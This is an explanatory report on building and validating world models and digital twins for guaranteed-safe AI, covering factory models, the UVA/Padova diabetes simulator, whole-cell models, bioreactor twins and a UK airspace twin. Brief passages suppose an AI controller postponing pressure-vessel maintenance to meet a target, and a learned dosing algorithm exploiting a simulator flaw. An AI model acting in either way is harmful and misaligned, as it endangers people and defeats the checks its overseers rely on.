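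*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) explains why checking a digital twin is hard to automate. Successive measurements from a machine depend on one another, which undermines the usual statistical rules for setting a threshold. If the twin predicts defects, a person may have to inspect the parts to find out whether it was right. A model's average prediction error may also have little to do with how well a controller that relies on it performs.

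Other researchers are trying to automate model building. *Data-Driven Resource Aggregation for Scalable Digital Twin and Simulation Model Generation* (2026) uses a plant's event logs to learn how it assigns jobs to machines, then tests whether a simplified model can reproduce the plant's main performance figures. *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (2026) gives a similar task to AI agents. Most of this work is still some way from being used in ordinary factories. *A Model-Based Approach to Automated Digital Twin Generation in Manufacturing* (2025) found limited research on automatic generation in industrial settings over the previous five years.

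Automatic updates would add more verification work for guaranteed-safe AI. A safety proof applies to the version of the model that the verifier checked. The verifier would have to check the model again after each update, or the original proof would have to cover every parameter value that the updates could produce.

### Fences, fixtures and the price of a mistake

Manufacturers can change the factory to suit the model. Fixtures hold each part in the same position, conveyors move it at a set speed, and a fence keeps people away from the robots. If a machine behaves unpredictably, the manufacturer can repair or replace it instead of modelling its quirks. Bioreactors in drug manufacture are harder to model because they contain living cells, which vary from batch to batch.

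HASH, a software company, is working with firms in manufacturing and in chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains to test methods from the ARIA programme that Dalrymple led. In May 2026 it reported that ARIA, in its revised thesis, had stepped back from the original research area on machine-learned world models, and that HASH was continuing to invest in such models.

The fence is also why factories can tolerate rough models. When someone opens a gate to a robot's enclosure, a safety switch stops the robot, even if the output forecast is wrong. A 9% error in that forecast leads to late orders or an unnecessary machine. An AI system that controlled a whole plant could cause harm that no fence prevents, for example by postponing maintenance on a pressure vessel to meet a target. The plant's production model would represent that decision as a few extra hours of output, so someone would still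 have to build and validate a model of how the vessel fails.

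## The diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

Medical researchers can't redesign the human body to suit a model, as a manufacturer can with a factory, and bodies differ far more than machines of the same make. Even so, in January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepted a type 1 diabetes simulator built by the Universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal trials of insulin-dosing algorithms. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022), a set of slides by one of the simulator's developers, calls the decision "an unprecedented event in the modeling community".

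In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients have to take insulin for life. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over the years. Too much can push glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the brain soon runs short of fuel because it stores almost none. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. Researchers used to test such algorithms on animals before they tested them on people.

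### One meal through the model

The simulator divides the body's glucose between two compartments. One represents the blood and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and the other represents slower tissues such as muscle and fat. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives this equation for the first compartment:

rate of change of Gp = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt.

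Gp and Gt are the amounts of glucose in the first and second compartments, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. EGP is the glucose that the liver and kidneys release, and Ra is the glucose that arrives from a meal. Uii is the glucose that the brain and red blood cells use, which is constant in the model. E is the glucose lost in urine, which is zero until glucose passes a threshold. The last two terms are the flows out to the slower tissues and back. Dividing Gp by a volume gives the concentration in the blood.

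Insulin acts through two other equations:

EGP = kp₁ − kp₂Gp − kp₃X_L

uptake by muscle and fat = (Vm₀ + Vmx·X) × Gt / (Km₀ + Gt).

X_L is the delayed insulin signal in the liver, and X is the delayed insulin signal in muscle and fat. kp₃ and Vmx determine how strongly a particular person's tissues respond to these signals.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) simulates a meal with 75 grams of carbohydrate and a dose of 5 units of insulin just before it. The food passes through two stomach compartments, one for solids and one for liquids, and then through the gut. The insulin takes effect slowly because it has to travel from under the skin into the blood.

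Suppose that 40 minutes after a meal the gut supplies 6 milligrams of glucose per kilogram of body weight per minute and the liver 1.2, while the brain and blood cells use 1 and a net 3 flows to muscle and fat. The first compartment then gains 3.2. If its volume is 1.9 decilitres per kilogram, blood glucose rises by about 1.7 mg/dL a minute. Three hours after the meal, the gut might supply 1.5 and the liver 0.7, while the brain and blood cells still use 1 and muscle and fat take 2.5. Glucose then falls by about 0.7 mg/dL a minute. If the insulin dose was too large, glucose keeps falling after the gut is empty, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

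### Three tracers and 204 volunteers

The model has 26 adjustable parameters, and measurements of glucose and insulin in the blood are not enough to set them. A steep rise in blood glucose after a meal could mean that the stomach empties fast or that the liver responds weakly to insulin. The developers therefore needed separate measurements of the flows, such as glucose entering the blood from the gut and from the liver.

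The simulator's developers estimated glucose flows from a study of 204 people without diabetes. Each volunteer ate a meal containing a chemically labelled form of glucose while researchers infused two other labelled forms into a vein. One infusion imitated the expected flow of glucose from the meal, and the other imitated the liver's expected output. This kept the ratio of labelled to ordinary glucose fairly steady, which makes the estimates of each flow more accurate. The developers could then fit each part of the model separately. For the liver, they used the measured glucose and insulin as inputs and adjusted the parameters until the output matched the measured glucose production.

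Published accounts name the funders, including the US National Institutes of Health and the diabetes charity JDRF, but give no sums or person-years for the simulator. The University of Virginia's *Racing for a Cure* mentions 14 years of research, but that covers the whole artificial pancreas. The measurements were probably a large part of the expense. *Tailoring the Padova Type 2 Diabetes Simulator for Treatment Guidance*, about a sister model, describes such tracer studies as expensive, time-consuming and very burdensome for patients. Running the simulator costs almost nothing by comparison. *Diabetes Technology* reports that it simulates 24 hours of automatic control for one patient in under two seconds, so a day for 300 patients takes less than ten minutes.

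### Three hundred virtual patients

A dose that is safe for the average patient can endanger someone who is unusually sensitive to insulin, so the developers needed to simulate a varied population. They fitted the model to each volunteer, which gave them 204 lists of parameters. From these they calculated the average of each parameter and the covariances, which describe how the parameters vary together. They then drew new lists at random from a distribution with those averages and covariances, and each new list became a virtual patient. The covariances matter because, if a responsive liver usually goes with responsive muscles, drawing the two values independently would produce too many virtual patients with only one of the two.

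The simulator's first version had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. One unit of insulin covers 10.5 grams of carbohydrate in the average virtual adult, who therefore needs about 7 units for the 75-gram meal. The most sensitive adult needs 3.6 units and the least sensitive needs 16, so the same 5-unit dose would be too much for the first and less than a third of what the second needs.

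The 204 volunteers were all adults without diabetes. To create virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, including children, the developers kept the volunteers' covariances and changed some of the averages (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). They assumed, for instance, that the liver releases more glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, and that insulin works better in children and worse in adolescents than in adults.

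If an algorithm keeps all 100 virtual adults safe, a tester can be 95% confident that it would do so for at least 97% of the adults the model could generate. Simulating thousands more would bring that figure close to 100%, but every extra patient would be generated from data on the same 204 volunteers. A metabolic trait that affects one person in 200 has a 36% chance of being absent from a group that size, in which case more simulation won't reveal it.

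Simulation permits tests that nobody could carry out on people. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at its maximum rate and empties its 300-unit insulin reservoir into the patient. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient among the most insulin-sensitive 1%. The same fall took more than two hours in one among the least sensitive 10%. Designers can use such results to work out how soon an alarm has to sound.

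### What the FDA accepted

The FDA accepted the simulator on 18 January 2008. On 17 April it allowed the Virginia team to begin a human trial based on simulation alone. The University of Virginia said at the time that this had cut development from several years to six months, although the several years are an estimate of how long animal work would have taken.

Kovatchev and colleagues described simulation as "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They added that the FDA had accepted the simulator for certain preclinical experiments, which is different from giving it an approval label. A good result in the simulator let researchers start testing an algorithm on people under supervision, but did not let a company sell the algorithm.

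The Jaeb Center, a clinical research organisation, held a full copy of the simulator and tested investigators' algorithms on it for a JDRF-funded research consortium. Cobelli counts 140 versions of these algorithms from about 16 projects, or about nine per project. By 2014, according to Dalla Man and colleagues, 32 academic groups had used the simulator. A model of the Spanish grid is of little use in Texas, but insulin works in much the same way in both places, so the simulator's cost was spread much more widely than a grid model's.

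*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* states that since 2008 nobody has used animals to design these control algorithms. Some testing still uses animals, however. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that simulation cannot include every disturbance a device will meet, and that animal tests are still necessary before human ones.

### Low blood sugar in the first version

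Kovatchev and colleagues report checking the original simulator against the spread of insulin needs among real patients, glucose records from children in a clinical trial, and episodes of moderately low glucose that researchers had induced in adults. They give no error figures. Visentin, who worked with the Padova developers, later wrote that nobody had validated the simulator against clinical data from people with type 1 diabetes before that project began, and evidently considered the earlier checks insufficient.

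Visentin's first test used 96 after-meal glucose records from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. For each record, all 100 virtual adults received the same carbohydrate and insulin as the real patient, and Visentin kept the virtual adult whose glucose matched best. In both versions of the simulator, over 99% of readings at normal and high glucose were either accurate or wrong in a harmless way, but the two versions differed sharply at low glucose.

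| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low readings that the simulator got right or missed harmlessly | n/a | 40.7% | 86.4% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

The 2008 version showed only about half of the real low-glucose episodes. This was a dangerous error because low glucose is the most immediate harm a dosing algorithm can cause. The FDA had relied on this version when it allowed the first human trial.

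Dalla Man and colleagues describe the repairs. In real patients, insulin becomes more effective as glucose drops below a certain level, so a fall can speed itself up. The 2013 version multiplies insulin's effect on muscle and fat by

1 + r₁ × risk,

where risk is zero at or above the patient's normal glucose and grows as glucose falls, until it levels off at 60 mg/dL. The developers also added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose, and lowered the patients' average fasting glucose from about 140 to 120 mg/dL to agree with recent trials.

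They also began to screen the virtual patients. One rule discards any patient whose combination of parameters is beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average. This removes patients who could not exist, but it may also remove those who resemble rare real people, who matter most in a safety test.

Visentin's matching method favored both versions of the simulator because it chose the best of 100 virtual patients after the real results were known. A good match shows that the virtual population includes someone who behaves like the real patient, but a prediction would require choosing that virtual patient beforehand. The grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers differed by 67% on average between the real patients and their matches, although Visentin argues that many of the real patients were using a poor value. No single virtual patient could match both dinner and breakfast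 for the same person.

### Breakfast, lunch and dinner

The mismatch between dinner and breakfast arose because a virtual patient in the first two versions responded to a given meal in exactly the same way at any hour. Dalla Man and colleagues note that the FDA had accepted both versions for a single meal only. That was adequate while trials lasted a day or two, but researchers were starting to plan trials lasting weeks.

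Visentin next fitted the 2013 model to 141 records, each about 20 hours long, from 47 patients. The model fit poorly until both food absorption and insulin response could vary during the day. It then accounted for 96% of the variation in glucose on average. Because Visentin adjusted the parameters separately for each record, the result shows that the equations are flexible enough to fit a day of real data, which is much easier than predicting one.

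Researchers repeated the three-tracer study at breakfast, lunch and dinner in 20 people with type 1 diabetes to find out how the response to insulin changes during the day. Insulin worked less well at breakfast on average, but people varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin sorted the participants into seven daily patterns and assigned one pattern to each virtual patient, using probabilities estimated from the data. Those probabilities are rough because each pattern had fewer than three people on average.

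Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, extended the simulator's validity to a full day, including the rise in glucose that many patients have at night. Users can add day-to-day variation. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* multiplies the response to insulin at each meal by a random factor that stays between 0.6 and 1.4 about 95% of the time. In a harsher test, it shifts each patient's response by up to 30% to check whether the algorithm still works when its settings are wrong.

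The upkeep of this simulator differs from that of a grid or factory model, since the system it models, human metabolism, did not change between 2008 and 2018. The developers needed new versions because they had found errors, and because users wanted answers about longer periods and lower glucose levels, which required new measurements each time.

### How much evidence the FDA asks for

The FDA published general rules for such models much later. In its December 2021 draft, the agency complained that companies often gave no clear rationale for why a model was credible for its context of use (quoted in Lenz, 2022, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*). Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, describes a nine-step framework based heavily on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The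 FDA published the final version as *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

Under V&V 40, a company states the question and the context of use, then rates the model's risk. The rating combines how much the decision relies on the model, relative to other evidence, with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The higher the risk, the more code verification, validation and uncertainty quantification the company should provide. The standard sets no universal limit on error, so the company must propose and justify its own targets.

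By this measure, the simulator's influence on the first human trial was high, because there were no animal results to consider alongside it. Medical supervision limited the possible harm. In the trial that supplied Visentin's 96 records, staff took blood every half hour after meals, and every 15 minutes if glucose was low or about to be. If a company offered the same simulator as its only evidence for an algorithm that patients would use alone at home, the simulator's influence and the possible harm would both be high, and 19 episodes in place of 37 would be hard to justify.

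Cobelli also lists the simulator among the tools behind the FDA's 2016 decision to let patients dose insulin from a Dexcom G5 sensor without a confirming finger-prick test. The simulations paired each of 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, such as how patients set their alarms and how often they checked their glucose, which made 20,000 combinations. Another 20,000 covered people who don't notice the symptoms of low glucose. The behaviour patterns are a small version of the list of possible behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for people in a world model.

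The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. A neural network that had learned to predict glucose from patients' records would need another route to acceptance, even if it predicted glucose more accurately than a mechanistic model.

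### Learned controllers and pregnant patients

Researchers now use the simulator to test algorithms that learn their own dosing rules. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning with a component that restricts unsafe doses, and tests the result on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children. It calls the simulator FDA-approved, which overstates the 2008 decision. It also uses Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation with only 30 virtual patients. An algorithm that learns in a simulator can learn doses that work only because of a flaw in the simulator, a danger that hardly arises when an engineer writes the dosing rule by hand.

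*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a recent review, calls the simulator the gold standard for checking artificial-pancreas algorithms but says that it has been "validated only in silico", meaning by computer. That overlooks Visentin's comparisons with real patients. However, the published comparisons cover a narrow range of conditions. The model did not include the effects of exercise, so Visentin left out the parts of the 47 patients' records that followed it.

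The next devices will need a broader model. *Metabolic Models, in Silico Trials, and Algorithms* (Cobelli, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on a fully automatic artificial pancreas, which would have to handle meals, exercise, stress and poor sleep without any input from the patient. It also discusses the menstrual cycle, pregnancy and menopause, all of which affect glucose control. Breakthrough T1D (formerly JDRF) describes a project to build a version of the simulator for pregnancy, using field data from pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. Such data are easier to collect than tracer measurements, but researchers can't use them to separate the liver's response from that of muscle.

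## Whole-cell models and bioreactor twins

The diabetes simulator needs only 26 adjustable parameters because it leaves out most of what happens in the body. Whole-cell models, by contrast, are meant to represent what every gene in a cell does, along with the molecules those genes produce. So far they cover only bacteria in any detail, and even the simplest bacterium has genes whose purpose nobody knows.

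### Twenty-eight submodels of one bacterium

Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) described the first such model in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite of the human urinary and genital tracts, because it has only 525 genes, whereas a human cell has more than 20,000. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA. The cell translates the RNA copies of most genes into proteins, many of which are enzymes that speed up chemical reactions.

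The Stanford team divided the cell's work into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and picked the mathematics that suited each one. For the breakdown of RNA, it used random events. If a type of RNA has a half-life of two minutes, each molecule has a 0.6% chance of breaking down in any given second. For metabolism, the team used flux-balance analysis, which needs few measured reaction speeds. In its basic form, the method assumes that the cell uses up each internal substance as fast as it makes it:

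S × v = 0,

where v is the list of reaction speeds and S is a table of how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or consumes. Many lists of speeds satisfy this equation, so the program usually looks for the one that gives the fastest growth.

To join the submodels, the program advances one second at a time. At the start of each second, it divides the available molecules among the 28 processes. Each submodel then runs independently, and the program combines the results into 16 variables that describe the whole cell. A cell takes about nine hours to divide, or some 32,000 steps. Markus Covert, who led the project, recalled in Scientific American's *Scientists Successfully Model a Living Cell with Software* that treating the processes as independent for a second was "a leap of faith", since nobody had proved it was valid.

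### Four years and 900 papers

Covert started writing code in February 2008, and the paper appeared in July 2012. The code's documentation, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues' *Mycoplasma genitalium whole-cell model*, lists five developers: three graduate students, a software engineer and Covert. If all five had worked on it full time throughout, the total would be about 22 person-years. The true figure is probably lower, but it excludes the work on the experiments behind the roughly 900 publications the team took its data from. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the code is nearly 3,000 pages long.

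Covert and two of the students spent two years collecting data from those papers. The model needed more than 1,900 parameters, and the published values did not always agree. For example, the measured amount of DNA in a cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of its chromosome. Much of the data came from other organisms because *M. genitalium* is hard to study in the laboratory.

*Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* (Karr, Williams and colleagues, 2015) explains that the published parameter values gave the wrong doubling time. The developers adjusted the parameters in a simplified version of the model, which took less computation to run, and then tuned the full model by hand. Covert remembers months when the simulated cell would not divide, and a period when it made huge amounts of the amino acid alanine and little else. The finished model doubles in about nine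 hours, as the real bacterium does, but this is weak evidence for the model because the team tuned it to do so.

### Removing one gene at a time

Karr and colleagues also tested the model against data they had not used to build it. Its simulated concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of published values for every molecule in one dataset and 70% of those in another. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and both datasets came from *Escherichia coli*, a different bacterium from the one modelled. The modelled processes used only 44.3% of the energy that real cells were observed to produce during growth.

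In a more demanding test, the team used the model to predict which genes the cell could live without. They ran more than 3,000 simulations, each with one gene disabled. The model classified 284 genes as essential and 117 as non-essential, and its classifications matched earlier laboratory experiments 79% of the time.

*Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that 382 of 525 genes are essential, so a rule that called every gene essential would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 79% for the model. The comparison is rough, because the model represents only the 401 genes with a known function. The model is also more useful than the rule, which can never identify a nonessential gene. But 79% accuracy would be far too low for a safety case that depended on a cell dying when it lost a particular gene.

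The team measured the growth of 12 of the altered strains in the laboratory, and two-thirds of the model's predictions were consistent with the results. The failures were useful for discovering biology. In one case, the model predicted that cells without a gene called *lpdA* would die, but real cells survived and grew slowly. The team searched the genome and found another enzyme that could probably do the same job at about 5% of its maximum speed. For a safety guarantee, though, it is worrying that the model had left out a backup route that kept the cell alive.

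Chance also affects the predictions. *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* repeated the tests ten times for each of 359 genes, and for 41 of them the simulated cell divided in some runs but not in others. The most common outcome for each gene matched the original simulations 97% of the time. This agreement shows that other people can reproduce the model's output, but not that the output is correct.

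One run takes about a day on a single processor core, so the original study's roughly 3,200 runs would have taken about 25 days on the team's 128-core cluster, which is not an extraordinary amount of computing.

### Contradictions in the data on *E. coli*

Covert's laboratory then modeled *E. coli*, which biologists have studied much more thoroughly. The new model, published in 2020, covers 1,214 genes, about a quarter of the bacterium's total. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, it has more than 19,000 parameters, and the developers reviewed about 12,000 papers to find about 1,200 they could use.

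With so much data in one model, the modelers could check whether measurements from different laboratories were compatible. Often they were not, as *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* also notes. The reported numbers and speeds of ribosomes, which make proteins, and of the enzymes that make RNA were too low to support the growth rates of real cells. Measured reaction speeds also conflicted with one another and with the cell's overall growth. Each measurement could look reasonable by itself, and the contradictions appeared only when the model combined them to simulate a whole cell.

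This matters for any plan to have AI systems read the scientific literature and write a world model from it, as Dalrymple once proposed. Even if a system copied every published value correctly, its simulated cell would still grow too slowly. Someone would have to work out which measurements were wrong, which may require repeating the experiments.

Answering new questions also requires adding parts to the model. *Whole-cell modeling of E. coli colonies enables quantification of single-cell heterogeneity* extends the model to colonies of bacteria exposed to two antibiotics, ampicillin and tetracycline. The researchers first had to rebuild the model in different software and add several submodels of how a cell responds to the drugs.

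### Simulating the minimal cell

Simplifying the cell also makes the problem easier. The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) made a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A by removing most of the genes that a related species can do without in the laboratory. JCVI-syn3A has 493 genes and divides about every 105 minutes.

In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues simulated a minimal cell in two ways. The detailed version places molecules in three dimensions, so they must drift into one another to react. Because this version was slow, the team simulated only eight cells, covering 20 minutes of each cell's life. A simpler version treats the cell as a well-stirred mixture, which let the team follow 207 cells through a whole cell cycle.

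Of those 207 simulated cells, 33 stalled because they ran out of a molecule they needed to take in sugar. The other 174 doubled their surface area in 97 minutes on average. The team compared this with the measured 105 minutes, but that measurement covers a whole population, which may include unhealthy cells. The simulated cells also copied their DNA too little. Copying starts at one point on the circular chromosome and finishes at another, and real growing cells had more than three copies of the starting point for each copy of the end point. In the model, this ratio could never exceed two because a new round of copying could not begin until the previous one had finished.

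Thornburg and colleagues took most reaction speeds from related organisms and overrode some measurements of the minimal cell itself. Experiments had counted 227 copies of one enzyme that breaks down sugar, but the team raised the number to 775, based on the enzyme's concentration in *E. coli*, to make the reaction fit known chemistry. The change may well be correct, since protein counts can be unreliable, but it means the model's sugar metabolism is partly based on data from *E. coli*.

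In March 2026, the same laboratory published a three-dimensional simulation of the complete cell cycle, including division. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which reproduces the measured ratio of starting points to end points. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the average length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one. It also reports that the team repeatedly used experimental results to refine the simulation, so the match is not an independent test.

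The laboratory had been publishing groundwork for this model since 2018. The final 50 runs took 15,000 GPU-hours, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). Each run used two GPUs for four to six days. One GPU only simulated the chromosome's movement, because without a dedicated GPU that work had nearly doubled the running time.

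| Model | Simulated time per run | Computing per simulated minute |
|---|---|---|
| *M. genitalium*, 2012 | About 9 hours | About 3 minutes on one processor core |
| Minimal cell, well stirred, 2022 | Up to 2 hours | About 2 minutes on ordinary processors |
| Minimal cell in three dimensions, 2022 | 20 minutes | 24–30 GPU-minutes |
| Minimal cell in three dimensions, 2026 | 105 minutes | 2–3 GPU-hours |

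ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports two remaining faults in the model. Only one ribosome at a time can read each RNA copy, while several can in real cells, so the model makes too little of some large proteins. It also uses an artificial force to push the two new chromosomes apart, because nobody knows how the real cell separates them.

A later study, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, examines that separation in more detail, but takes its cell's growth and timing from the average of the 50 runs. The DNA copying speed, 100 letters a second, comes from measurements of another mycoplasma. At that speed, two copying machines need about 45 minutes to cover the minimal cell's 543,000 letters. If the minimal cell actually copies its DNA at a different speed, the simulated chromosomes will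 separate on the wrong schedule, even when the program calculates the forces on them accurately.

### What more computing would not fix

At $2 per GPU-hour, the 50 runs of 2026 would have cost $30,000, or $600 per cell. That is very little compared with the cost of eight years of work by several laboratories. A budget a hundred times larger would pay for 5,000 cells or a finer grid, but we still wouldn't know how the chromosomes separate.

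It also would not explain the genes whose function is unknown. JCVI counts 92 of these among the minimal cell's 493 genes, down from 149 in the version it announced in 2016. Because researchers deliberately stripped this cell down, many of the 92 are probably there because the cell grows badly or dies without them. Thornburg and colleagues put the share of *E. coli* genes with unclear function at 38%.

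Computing does limit one part of the work, the search for parameter values. Karr and colleagues counted 1,462 quantitative parameters in the *M. genitalium* model. Changing them one at a time, and running 32 simulated cells for each change, would take 128 years on one core, or about seven weeks on a thousand cores. This would show only how sensitive the model is around one set of values.

Karr and colleagues thought cheap cloud computing and collaboration could solve this problem, and they organised a competition to find better methods. They altered 15 parameters in a copy of the model, generated artificial data from it and gave ten teams 15 weeks to recover the values. The teams knew all the equations and had a list of 30 parameters that included the altered ones. The computing service also mistakenly showed them how far their guesses were from the true values, and four teams used this information.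 Biologists who fit a model to a real cell have none of these advantages. If their equations omit a reaction, they may still find parameter values that fit the available data but fail under new conditions.

A sound over-approximation of a cell would also be hard to build. An engineer can put a range on a water tank's drain because everyone knows what a drain does, but nobody knows which quantity needs a range for a gene of unknown function. Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, uses the difficulty of simulating cells in a wider argument against physical safety proofs. The experience of these teams supports the narrower point that experimenters have to find out what is in a cell before anyone can estimate the cost of a trustworthy model of it.

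### Models that learn from measured cells

Learned cell models are an attempt to work around this lack of knowledge. Researchers train a neural network on measurements of gene activity, usually counts of the RNA from each gene in millions of individual cells, instead of writing equations for each process. The most informative measurements come from experiments in which researchers switch different genes on or off in different cells and record how the other genes respond. The trained network should then be able to predict the response to a change nobody has tried.

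It needs this ability because experiments can cover only a tiny share of the possible changes. Twenty thousand human genes form about 200 million pairs. Measuring 100 cells for each pair would take 20 billion cells, which even at one cent each would cost $200 million for one cell type under one set of conditions.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested whether such networks can fill the gaps. One test used human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the networks on all the single genes and half the pairs, then used them to predict the other half. A simple baseline added up the separate effects of the two genes in each pair. If one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and the other halves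 it, this method predicts no change. The baseline had a lower error than every network, even though it can't represent any interaction between two genes.

The researchers also tested the networks on genes that were never altered in the training data. For these genes, the baseline always predicted the average result of all the genetic changes in that data, and no network consistently beat it. The networks date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Even so, different genetic changes often set off similar responses, so a model can get a respectable accuracy score without having learned what distinguishes one gene from another.

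### Bioreactor twins

Drug manufacturers grow cells in tanks called bioreactors to make antibodies and other proteins. They need to predict only a few aspects of the cells' behavior. A typical digital twin of a bioreactor tracks the density of living cells, the nutrients, some waste products and the amount of drug, and leaves out individual genes.

Most such twins include some version of a growth equation that Jacques Monod proposed in the 1940s:

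growth rate = μ × G / (K + G).

Here G is the concentration of a nutrient such as glucose, μ is the cells' maximum growth rate, and K is the concentration at which they grow at half that rate. If G is nine times K, the cells grow at 90% of their maximum rate. A second equation subtracts the glucose the cells consume, so the twin can predict when operators need to add more.

The equation can forecast growth without explaining why cells grow, because engineers estimate μ and K from previous runs with the same cells and use new measurements to correct the forecast before the errors build up. Suppose the twin expects the cells to double every day, but they grow 5% more slowly. After four days without a measurement, the forecast will be 15% too high. If staff count the cells every day and restart the forecast from the new count, each day's prediction will be only about 3.5% too high, plus any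 error in the count itself. If the count can be wrong by 10%, a more accurate cell counter would improve the predictions more than a better growth equation would.

Experiments probably account for most of the cost of a twin. Manufacturers seldom publish that cost, but the time the experiments take gives a rough idea of it. A run with mammalian cells commonly lasts about two weeks, and laboratories can operate dozens of small vessels at once. With 24 vessels, a team could complete 48 runs in a month, varying the temperature, acidity and feeding between them. That is little work compared with the two years Covert's team spent just collecting published data.

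An inexpensive bioreactor twin has a narrow context of use. A new cell line needs new values of μ and K. Moving from a small vessel to a tank that holds thousands of litres also changes how well the contents mix, so some cells may be short of oxygen while a sensor elsewhere in the tank shows plenty. An equation for growth and feeding can't detect a virus in the tank, which is one reason manufacturers test each batch in a laboratory before release, whatever the twin predicted.

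## A digital twin of UK airspace for testing AI controllers

Project Bluebird built a digital twin of UK airspace to train and test AI agents (programs that choose instructions for aircraft) without endangering anyone. Once an agent starts directing the simulated aircraft, the twin can no longer be corrected against real flights, because the real aircraft are following a human controller's instructions. Staff can correct a bioreactor twin, by comparison, every day by counting the cells.

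The partners are NATS, which provides most of the UK's air traffic control; the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; and the University of Exeter. In July 2021 Exeter announced a £13.75 million collaboration, which then also included Cambridge. *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, published by the industry's trade association, CANSO, describes a five-year programme with £3 million from a government research council. IBTimes UK later reported that the total was £15 million and that the government was paying most of it, which is hard to reconcile with the £3 million.

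These sums cover the AI agents as well as the twin, and the partners have not published separate figures. NATS's *Project Bluebird* reports more than 40 experts on the project. Forty people working full time for five years would be 200 person-years, but the true figure is probably lower. The cost is now spread across other uses too. NATS has adapted the twin to help select trainee controllers, and Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* is an open-source version.

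### Recorded traffic around a simulated sector

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, from 19,500 feet upwards. NATS divides this airspace into 32 sectors and merges them into 5 to 15 groups, depending on traffic. One controller usually gives the instructions in each group, and must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

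NATS supplied records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including flight plans, controllers' instructions and a radar position about every six seconds. A user chooses one or more sectors for the agent to control, and the twin replays the recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the twin switches from replaying its recorded track to simulating its flight. The simulated aircraft fly through a "true" wind, but the agent receives only a wind forecast.

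A single sector runs about 50 times faster than real time, so an agent can get 1,000 hours of practice in 20 hours.

### A learned correction to the physics

The twin's flight model starts from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), an industry-standard model from the European agency Eurocontrol. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, its main equation is

rate of climb = f × (thrust − drag) × airspeed / (mass × g),

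where g is the acceleration due to gravity and f determines how much of the energy goes into changing height instead of speed. Suppose f is 1 and drag exceeds thrust by 30 kilonewtons on a 60-tonne aircraft flying at 200 metres per second. The aircraft then descends at about 2,000 feet a minute. If the excess is really 33 kilonewtons, it descends at about 2,200, and after five minutes it is 1,000 feet lower than predicted. That error is as large as the required vertical separation.

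BADA predicts the same descent for every aircraft of one type in the same conditions. Real descents vary because aircraft differ in weight, airlines follow different procedures and pilots respond at different speeds. Bluebird's developers therefore replaced BADA's drag with

drag(h) = average(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …,

where h is height. Each φ is a curve that describes one common way in which recorded descents differ from the average, and each α is a number that sets how strongly a particular flight shows that pattern. The developers treat airspeed in the same way, and for climbs they correct thrust instead of drag.

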